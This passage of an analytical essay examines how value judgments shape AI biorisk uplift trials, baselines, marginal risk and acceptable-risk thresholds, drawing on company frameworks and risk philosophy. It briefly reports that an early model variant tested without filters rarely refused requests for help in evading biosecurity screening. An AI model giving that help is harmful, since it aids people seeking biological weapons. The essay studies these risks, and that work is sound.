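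A statistically significant effect isn't necessarily an important one, because significance depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect. A trial with a million participants could detect a gain of a tenth of a point, while a trial with 50 could easily miss a doubling. So "we found no significant uplift" may mean that the uplift is small, or only that the trial was too small to detect it. When a company writes that a model could "significantly help" someone build a weapon, it presumably means that the help would be large, and a statistical test can't determine how large the help must be to count.

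### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The companies' thresholds differ in whom the model helps, how much it helps and what that help is compared with. The table shows the wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
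| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enough to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or to complete the whole process without people | Nothing stated |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Ability to "significantly help" | Nothing stated in the threshold |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Enough to replace scarce world-leading specialists | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

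OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so any help that novices get from a chatbot counts toward the threshold. A 2023 baseline includes GPT-4, so anything GPT-4 could already do counts as background. The 2021 date also affects which capabilities OpenAI tracks, because it requires a harm to be new relative to tools available "as of 2021".

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons depends least on an adjective. A model reaches it if a team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred specialists. Disagreements about whether a model has reached it would mostly be about biology and what specialists contribute.

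OpenAI's High threshold is less specific. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, that is the difference between a hundred potential weapon makers and a million. The word "meaningful" can't settle which number applies, because somebody has to decide how many potential weapon makers are too many.

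OpenAI may soon change this wording. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on the way, though OpenAI still used the existing one when it rated Astra in September.

### One model and three baselines

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of the baseline. Suppose that novices succeed at some dangerous task 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 4% with the best models of 2023, 7% with today's open-weight models and 8% with a new model that a company is about to release. The last column gives roughly how many people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of a result that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

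| Baseline | Success without the new model | Gain in points | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 6 | 4 | 200 |
| Models of 2023 | 4% | 4 | 2 | 550 |
| Today's open-weight models | 7% | 1 | 1.1 | 11,000 |

The new model is the same in every row, but a company could truthfully report that the model quadruples novices' success rate or that it raises the rate by about a seventh, depending on the comparison. If the comparison is with today's open-weight models, the company could also report that it found no significant uplift, because no trial of this kind has had anywhere near the 22,000 participants needed to detect the difference.

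Much about these baselines is factual. Experiments can measure how often people succeed with each set of tools, even if nobody can fully restore the internet of 2021. Whether the open-weight models will stay available and whether malicious people would know how to use them are also factual questions.

Each baseline also answers a different factual question. The 2021 baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do, while the open-weight baseline shows what would change if this one company withheld its model. Someone who has chosen one of these questions doesn't need a further value judgment to choose the baseline, because the question determines it.

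But deciding which question should govern a release often reflects a view about responsibility. One view is that a company is responsible only for what it adds to what already exists. Another is that the companies that made AI models are jointly responsible for the rise from 2% to 8%, and that none of them may count the others' releases as part of the baseline. A company's own older products raise the same issue, since with a 2023 baseline OpenAI wouldn't be responsible for what GPT-4 contributed.

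If each company is responsible only for the uplift its own model adds, then two companies can together cause an increase for which neither is responsible. Suppose they release equally capable models on the same day, and together the models raise novices' success rate from 2% to 8%. Withdrawing either model would leave the rate at 8%, because novices could use the other. Each company can therefore say that its own model adds no uplift, even though the two models together quadrupled the success rate. A complete record of what people could do with which tools would not show who should be held responsible for the increase.

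Value judgments can enter "meaningful uplift" twice, when someone picks the baseline and when someone decides how large a gain matters. Both can be separated from the measurement, unlike the evaluation in "cruel" as inseparabilists understand it. A company that publishes the success rates for every baseline lets readers with other values redo both steps. It helps to choose the baseline before the results come in. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes setting criteria as part of the planning stage in standard risk management, before any analysis.

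### From the first trials to Claude Opus 4

The first well-known trials appeared in January 2024 and tested planning on paper. RAND, an American research organization, had small teams plan hypothetical biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant.

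The models soon improved. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The system card Anthropic released with Opus 4 reports average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4.

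Anthropic's analysis of the threat had indicated in advance that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk "at acceptable levels", while 5 times or more, or a gain of 0.8 (80 points on the scale), would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

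The caution was reasonable because, in groups this small, a few unlucky participants could have lowered the control group's average from 25% to 22.5%, which would have made the ratio exactly 2.8. A separate problem was that no model could have reached either of the upper lines unless the control group had scored 20% or less.

Deloitte graded how well each plan covered the key steps, not whether it would succeed, and every participant made at least one critical error. If a plan that scores 63% and a plan that scores 25% would both fail, the first is no more dangerous in one sense, but it is more dangerous in another because its author has fewer mistakes left to fix. Anthropic called trials of this kind much weaker proxies for the real world. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether evaluations like those behind the decision measure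 the real danger at all.

Anthropic's choice of baseline was not quite consistent either. The system card defines success relative to the tools available in 2023, but the control group had only basic internet resources. In September 2025 Anthropic defended this baseline by calling the internet the "most easily accessible alternative". That is a factual reason if the internet is what a novice without Claude would turn to, but by then many novices would probably have turned to another chatbot.

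In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

A trial's result also depends on whom the model is helping. In Anthropic's 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without. The ratio, about 1.7, is lower than Opus 4's, although Mythos Preview is a much stronger model. The trials differed in other ways too, but experts score higher without help, which leaves less room for a large ratio. Experts may still be the most dangerous people to help.

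### The randomized trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus, with almost no guidance. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the leading models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

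The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are reasonably compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters, and also with models multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise the internet group's rate from about 7% to 17%.

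The trial had little power to detect an effect because so few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The model group did better on other measures. The team divided the tasks into 22 steps, and more people in the model group than in the internet group completed 21 of them. On one task, 69% of the model group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). If statistical significance were the test of importance, the help on this task would count as important only among regular attendees.

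After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave a likely effect of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that AI models had not substantially increased novices' ability to complete complex procedures but had probably helped modestly. They warned against using the trial to estimate the worst case, and said there is no agreement on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

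Other readers stressed different parts of the same result. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it had "some confidence there was not a large effect". A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), said the result implied less risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores, but that trials like this could underestimate what models can do. Participants may be slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image to ask about it.

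A second study from early 2026 seems to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took many hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The groups were small, with 10 people who alternated between the two conditions and 47 who each worked in one, but the effect was large enough to detect.

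These findings are compatible, since knowing what to do and being able to do it by hand are different abilities. But "uplift to novices" could refer to either. Someone who thinks attackers mainly lack knowledge should be alarmed by the computer study, while someone who thinks they mainly lack practical skill will find the laboratory trial more reassuring. That disagreement is about facts, and better experiments could narrow it. Both studies used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best available.

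The laboratory trial changed some people's estimates of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed 77 people beforehand, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good records. Their median prediction was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues). The virologists' predictions were the least accurate. The survey also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the trial's results came out. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest did not change theirs.

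The forecasters also considered a future trial in which models raise novices' success from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%. They thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the outbreak risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

Whether such an increase would be meaningful depends on which figure a person considers. An extra 0.4 percentage points sounds small, but if every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, it would amount to 400 expected deaths in a single year. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither determines what a society should give up to avoid the increase.

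### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline, rather than the total risk once the model is available. The idea became prominent in 2024, when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied it to open-weight models. They thought critics of these models often described what the models could do without asking what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. Their framework also considered existing defenses and how easily new ones could be built. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

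The best reason to look at marginal risk is that a decision about one model can change only that part of the risk. In the invented example, withholding the new model would lower novices' success from 8% to 7%, but nothing the company decided could return it to the 2021 level of 2%. Withholding the model would also do harm, for instance to researchers who could have used it to develop vaccines. A rule that used 2021 as its baseline would eventually require strong safeguards even for a model less capable than any that people can already download.

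Anthropic uses similar reasoning to explain why it dropped its commitment to keep risk acceptable. It argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

By 2025 critics were warning that a moving baseline can let total risk rise unnoticed. Suppose a rule permits any model that raises novices' success rate by less than 20% relative to the best model already available. If each new model raises it by 15%, the rule permits every release. After ten releases, the success rate has risen from 2% to 8%, although nobody approved a fourfold increase. The trials would be unlikely to reveal the rise, because a 15% step is far too small for them to detect.

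Defenders of marginal risk can answer that this is a reason to track total risk as well, and doesn't make the marginal figure wrong. That seems right, but somebody then has to be responsible for the total, and a company that considers only the risk it adds is not taking that responsibility. Companies also have a motive to expect that others will release something similar anyway. The argument also applies to benefits. If other models can already do nearly everything a new one can, researchers lose little if the new one is withheld.

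OpenAI's framework combines a fixed baseline with a moving one. The High threshold in biology is tied to a 2021 baseline, so it doesn't rise as competitors improve. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

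*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes this clause, mainly because of the promise to disclose, though its author doesn't trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the other developer. Even a company that kept every promise could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. The word "meaningfully" limits this, but the clause doesn't specify a baseline or an amount.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, describes OpenAI's newest flagship model as still "highly capable" in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct leap. The two comparisons therefore give very different results, since the model adds little capability relative to its predecessors but presumably a great deal relative to the tools of 2021. The small change in capability did not guarantee a small change in risk. When SecureBio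 tested an early variant with the external filters off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, unlike earlier models tested the same way. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

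## Acceptable risk

An estimate of the risk of releasing a model depends on more than how much uplift the model gives. It also depends on how many people will try to misuse the model, how often safeguards will stop them, and how much damage the rest will do. Calling the risk "acceptable" seems to be an obvious value judgment, but the estimate itself may also contain value judgments.

### What goes into an estimate of risk

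The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common meanings of the word. It can refer to an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, its expected severity, or the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. Expected severity is the standard technical meaning in many fields, and some risk analysts regard it as the only correct one. It entered risk analysis through a study of US reactor safety in 1975. To calculate it, an analyst lists the possible harmful outcomes, multiplies the probability (p) of each by its severity (s), and adds up the results:

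risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 300. Its risk is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 expected deaths a year.

The probabilities are factual, however hard they are to estimate, but the severities are at most partly factual. Somebody has to decide which outcomes count as harms. Deaths obviously do, but people disagree about lost jobs, spoiled landscapes and shifts in political power. Somebody also has to decide how many serious injuries are as bad as one death.

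Counting only deaths doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose one plant has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 people with about 10 years left to live, and another has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would kill 20 children with about 70 years left. The first plant is riskier measured in expected deaths (0.5 a year against 0.2), but the second is riskier measured in expected years of life lost (14 a year against 5). No further fact about the plants shows which measure to use.

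Adding up expected deaths also treats a 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths as equal to a 1-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. Many people think the second is worse, since a society may never recover from losing a million people at once. An analyst can allow for this by giving a million deaths a severity of more than a million, but then has to decide how much more. The sum is also the same whether the harm falls on the plant's owners or on neighbors who get nothing from the plant.

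### Möller on risk and safety

The Swedish philosopher Niklas Möller argues that risk and safety are themselves thick concepts. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on an EU-funded research project of his describes two opposing camps in risk research. One treats risk as an objective property of the world, so that a bridge either is or isn't safe to cross. The other treats risk as a product of individual or cultural attitudes, with no further fact about it. Möller rejects both views. He thinks no correct analysis of risk can leave out evaluation, and that in this respect risk is more like justice than like an electron, but he denies that this makes it a matter of opinion.

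Möller thinks no natural measure of risk can capture how uncertain the estimates are, how the harm is distributed, or where to draw borders, for instance around what counts as harm. To see why uncertainty matters, suppose engineers estimate a one-in-a-million yearly chance of collapse for each of two bridges. One has a design with a century of records behind it, while the other uses a new material, so its estimate is little better than a guess. The expected harm is the same, but most people would call the first bridge safer.

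Someone who thinks risk is just expected harm can reply that the engineers should have raised their guess, because the new bridge might be much weaker than they think. That reply often works. But if one in a million is already the average over everything they consider possible, they have no reason to raise it. Anyone who still prefers the old bridge is then giving weight to uncertainty itself, and has to decide how much.

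People can still be wrong about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous. This person is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. A whole culture that feared their poison would be mistaken too.

The opposing view is that risk is a plain quantity and only "acceptable" involves a value judgment. The American scientist William Lowrance argued in 1976 that measuring risk is scientific, whereas judging whether something is safe is political. Standard risk management follows a similar division. Ziosi and colleagues describe one stage for estimating how likely and severe the consequences are, and a later one for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The division is attractive because it keeps experts from deciding, in the name of science, which risks everyone else must accept.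 An engineer and an anti-nuclear campaigner can agree that a nuclear plant causes 0.8 expected deaths a year and disagree only about whether to close it.

Part of this dispute is about what "risk" means. Once somebody has fixed the scale of severity, risk in the technical sense is simply a quantity, much as inflation is once economists have chosen the weights. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical definitions have had almost no effect on how people use the word outside technical work, so someone who calls the new bridge riskier isn't misusing the word.

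Möller is right that assessing a risk involves value judgments even before anyone calls it acceptable. A regulator who receives a single number can't see how the harms were weighted. But Elstein and Hurka, who think thick concepts can be separated into facts and values, could also accept that risk isn't purely descriptive. An analyst can report deaths, injuries, ages and uncertainties separately, so that readers with other values can apply their own weights. Risk therefore seems easier to separate into facts and values than cruelty, provided the analyst publishes this breakdown.

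### Accepting options rather than risks

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1984, first published 1981) that the phrase "acceptable risk" is misleading because people accept options rather than risks, and each option comes with some risk, cost and benefit.

Nobody can say whether a 2% risk of death is acceptable without knowing the alternatives. A patient may agree to an operation with a 2% chance of killing her because she has a 30% chance of dying without it. If doctors then find a drug that works equally well and kills 0.1% of patients, she should refuse the operation, although nothing about the operation has changed. The best option isn't always the least risky one, since a person can reasonably take a somewhat greater risk for a much greater benefit.

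The same five researchers had already addressed the problem for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980). Their argument is awkward for a regulator, who would like one number that applies to every plant. In a later article also called *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) applied it against the idea that regulators can ignore any risk below some very low level. He argued that even a tiny risk may be too much if a technology has no benefits or a safer one would do the same job.

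Fischhoff also argued that anyone deciding whether a risk is acceptable should consider the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. Fischhoff listed considerations that a probability leaves out, including how familiar the risk is, whether people took it on voluntarily, and whether anyone compensates them for it. If a factory exposes the family next door to a one-in-a-million chance of death, the family has grounds for complaint that a climber who chooses the same chance does not.

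Fixed limits are still useful because a company that may always argue that its project's benefits outweigh the risk to its neighbors will usually conclude that they do. A limit set in advance makes this argument harder to make and saves regulators from comparing every option each time. It works best as a summary of earlier comparisons, and it can go out of date when the options change.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

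Some mature industries set limits on acceptable risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft could fail in about a hundred such ways and gave each an equal share of that rate, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. The arithmetic is neutral, but it starts from a judgment that new aircraft should be at least about as safe as existing ones. People who thought existing aircraft too dangerous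 would have started from a lower figure.

Nobody can check the limit by flying one aircraft, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers have to calculate the probability from the failure rates of components, and the result can be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if they fail independently, but a single fire could destroy them all.

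The UK nuclear industry has two limits for the risk a plant poses to a member of the public. A chance of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, regulators tolerate the risk only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

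Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 nearby residents to a 1-in-50,000 annual risk of death, and a new filter would halve that risk. The filter would prevent an average of one death a century. If it costs £10,000 a year, the operator pays £1 million for each death prevented and should probably install it. If it costs £1 million a year, the operator pays £100 million per death prevented, which many people would call grossly disproportionate. The two limits settle the extreme cases with numbers, but someone still has to judge what is reasonable for risks between them.

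Engineers often set a margin instead of a probability. They commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they predict, and the highest permitted dose of a substance in food has traditionally been a hundredth of the highest dose that had no visible ill effect on animals. These margins also protect against dangers whose probability nobody has been able to estimate, which is close to what Möller thinks safety requires.

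Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator's choice between kinds of criteria may reflect an ethical view, which regulators rarely make explicit. A limit on expected deaths fits the view that total welfare is what matters, whereas requiring the consent of the people affected fits a concern for their rights. Limits can also take fairness into account. For instance, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

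### How the unit of exposure changes the verdict

The aviation limit applies per flight-hour, and the British limits apply per plant per year. Changing the unit can change whether a risk counts as acceptable, even when the facts stay the same.

Suppose a town can get its electricity from one large nuclear plant or five small ones nearby, and a rule permits any plant whose yearly risk to a resident is below one in a million.

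| | One large plant | Five small plants |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death from each plant | 2 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Verdict if the limit applies to each plant | Too risky | Acceptable |
| Yearly risk of death from all the plants | 2 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Verdict if the limit applies to each resident | Too risky | Too risky |

If the rule applies to each plant, it selects the five small plants, which are twice as dangerous for the people who live there. If it applies to each resident, it rejects both options. A rule that limited the risk per unit of electricity could permit the large plant and reject the small ones.

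Residents have good reason to prefer a limit on their total risk, because that is what they are exposed to. But an operator controls only its own plant, and may think it unfair to lose its license because another company built four more.

AI developers face the same problem. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company whose release adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. If all developers together make 30 such releases a year, and each adds a separate chance of this size, the total added risk is 0.3% a year and about 3% over a decade. The same releases can therefore meet a limit set per release and exceed one set per decade.

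### Explicit risk thresholds for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these by estimates of risk, by what a model can do, or in other ways. Most frameworks have used capability thresholds, which stand in for a level of risk on the assumption that models become too risky without extra safeguards when they cross them. Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether companies' thresholds keep risk acceptable, because the companies had not stated how much risk they would accept.

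"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" proposes stating explicitly how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how far a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Developers would then work backward from that limit to decide how capable a model may be.

Suppose a society will tolerate one extra successful attack of some kind per century because of a model, and 20 groups attempt such an attack each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.05 percentage points, since 20 × 0.0005 is 0.01 extra attacks a year. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from getting any help, the limit for the model without safeguards rises to 0.5 percentage points. A developer could adopt this limit as its capability threshold and test for it.

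A calculation like this separates the value judgment (one attack per century) from the factual estimates (20 groups, nine in ten), so people who disagree can see which number they reject. Koessler and colleagues argue that explicit thresholds would also help companies direct safety spending consistently, and would make it harder for them to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result. Thresholds would also let companies use any safeguards that keep the risk low enough, rather than committing them to particular ones too early.

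The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. If 200 groups attempt the attack instead of 20, the same capability threshold permits one extra attack per decade. No uplift trial so far has been large enough to detect a change of half a percentage point. A company that has to stay under a limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates, and with inputs this uncertain it could do so without stating anything false. Finally, one AI model has so many uses that listing what could go wrong is much harder than it is for a reactor.

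Koessler and colleagues also see it as a drawback of risk thresholds that setting them requires difficult trade-offs between values. Someone has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and choose how to treat uncertainty about all of these. But capability thresholds require the same trade-offs and make them harder to see, so this seems a weak reason to avoid stating risk thresholds.

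They recommend that companies define risk thresholds now and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should count for more. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, because how much risk to accept is a question for society as a whole.

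### Acceptance criteria under the EU Code of Practice

The EU has so far left companies to make most of the decision about which risks are acceptable. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to fulfill them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the Code is voluntary because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Act's duties for these developers took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

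Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter promise in its fourth commitment to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", judge their models by them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead (artificialintelligenceact.eu). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that companies must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what models can do. But each company decides for itself which level is acceptable.

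Fixing the criteria in advance keeps a company from raising its tolerance just before a profitable release, but it doesn't make the tolerance reasonable. Two companies could measure the same risk, reach opposite decisions and both comply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the Code. It sets three tiers each for hacking ability, weapons and loss of control, and the top tier for hacking repeats the wording of the Critical level in OpenAI's other framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped, but describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory".

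The tiers describe what models can do without giving a probability of harm. Reaching the top tier doesn't make a model's risk unacceptable. OpenAI bases its decision on residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, and promises not to deploy a model if that risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It decides whether a model has reached a tier by making a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. To be cautious, it treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. But two people could accept all the test results and still disagree about whether the residual risk was acceptable, and the tiers would not resolve their disagreement.

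### Anthropic's change of standard in February 2026

Anthropic once promised to meet an absolute standard. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund found an implied promise to pause in this wording.

The commitment always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's exception was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

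The policy also never gave a general figure for acceptable risk. Anthropic used numbers in particular cases, such as a 2.8-fold uplift when it tested Claude Opus 4, but these were proxies for levels of risk it had not stated.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the absolute standard. Because its argument is about the combined risk from all developers, the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose models could greatly accelerate AI research make a "strong argument" that they won't cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone.

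Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the protections that later thresholds seemed to require, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were more than any company could achieve alone.

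Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections already in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report every three to six months that assesses the risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what other developers' models already do. If Anthropic judges that the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must describe how it compares with competitors and what it has done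 to promote regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

### The dispute over the dropped commitment

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organization GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken a promise to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Pausing as promised would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, and might have moved others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, along with a defense of the release, won't have the same effect.

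They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and, in most cases, decides what the public may read. It could easily have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation.

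Some critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic had let people believe the promise to pause was binding, despite the exception.

They still reached a more positive view, mainly by comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and because the new reports cover models that Anthropic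 uses only internally.

Their worry about the exception also applies to the new policy. A company that is allowed to go ahead because its own contribution is small still benefits from finding that it is small. Having to report the absolute risk as well makes this harder to hide, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

Fischhoff and colleagues' argument supports Anthropic up to a point. If people accept options rather than risks, a company should compare releasing a model with what would happen if it didn't. A pause that only lets less careful developers take the lead may be the worse option. The argument also explains how Anthropic could call the total risk unacceptable and still release a model without contradicting itself. "Unacceptable" would describe the situation all developers have created, and the release would be the best choice open to one of them.

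But a society has options that a company lacks, such as restricting every developer at once. A release can be Anthropic's best option even when the race it belongs to is one of society's worst, and a company that takes the race as given is judging only its own choices. The people exposed to the risk also don't approve the report, though Fischhoff thought that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering their views. Williams and Freund were more hopeful than Anthropic that a pause by Anthropic would change what other companies and governments do. Whether it would is a factual question, but how much risk Anthropic is justified in imposing on other people because its competitors would do the same is a value judgment.

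Anthropic clarified in April that it is free to pause development whenever it sees fit. Its policy still requires delays in two situations involving models that reach its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, while its own protections are weaker. If competitors are close behind and their safety is uncertain, neither condition holds, and Anthropic decides for itself whether to delay.

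## Value judgments in deciding when the evidence is enough

Anthropic's two conditions for delaying a model require "clear" or "strong" evidence, and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. This decision involves values even if every word in the policy is purely descriptive. Suppose a laboratory replaced "dangerous capability" with "can guide an untrained person through making a certain virus". Whether a model can do this is a factual question, but tests will leave some doubt about the answer. How much doubt people should tolerate depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

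Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The argument that inductive risk brings values into science doesn't depend on Putnam's argument about words like "cruel". Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) treats them as separate criticisms of value-free science, so a reply to one doesn't answer the other.

### Rudner's argument

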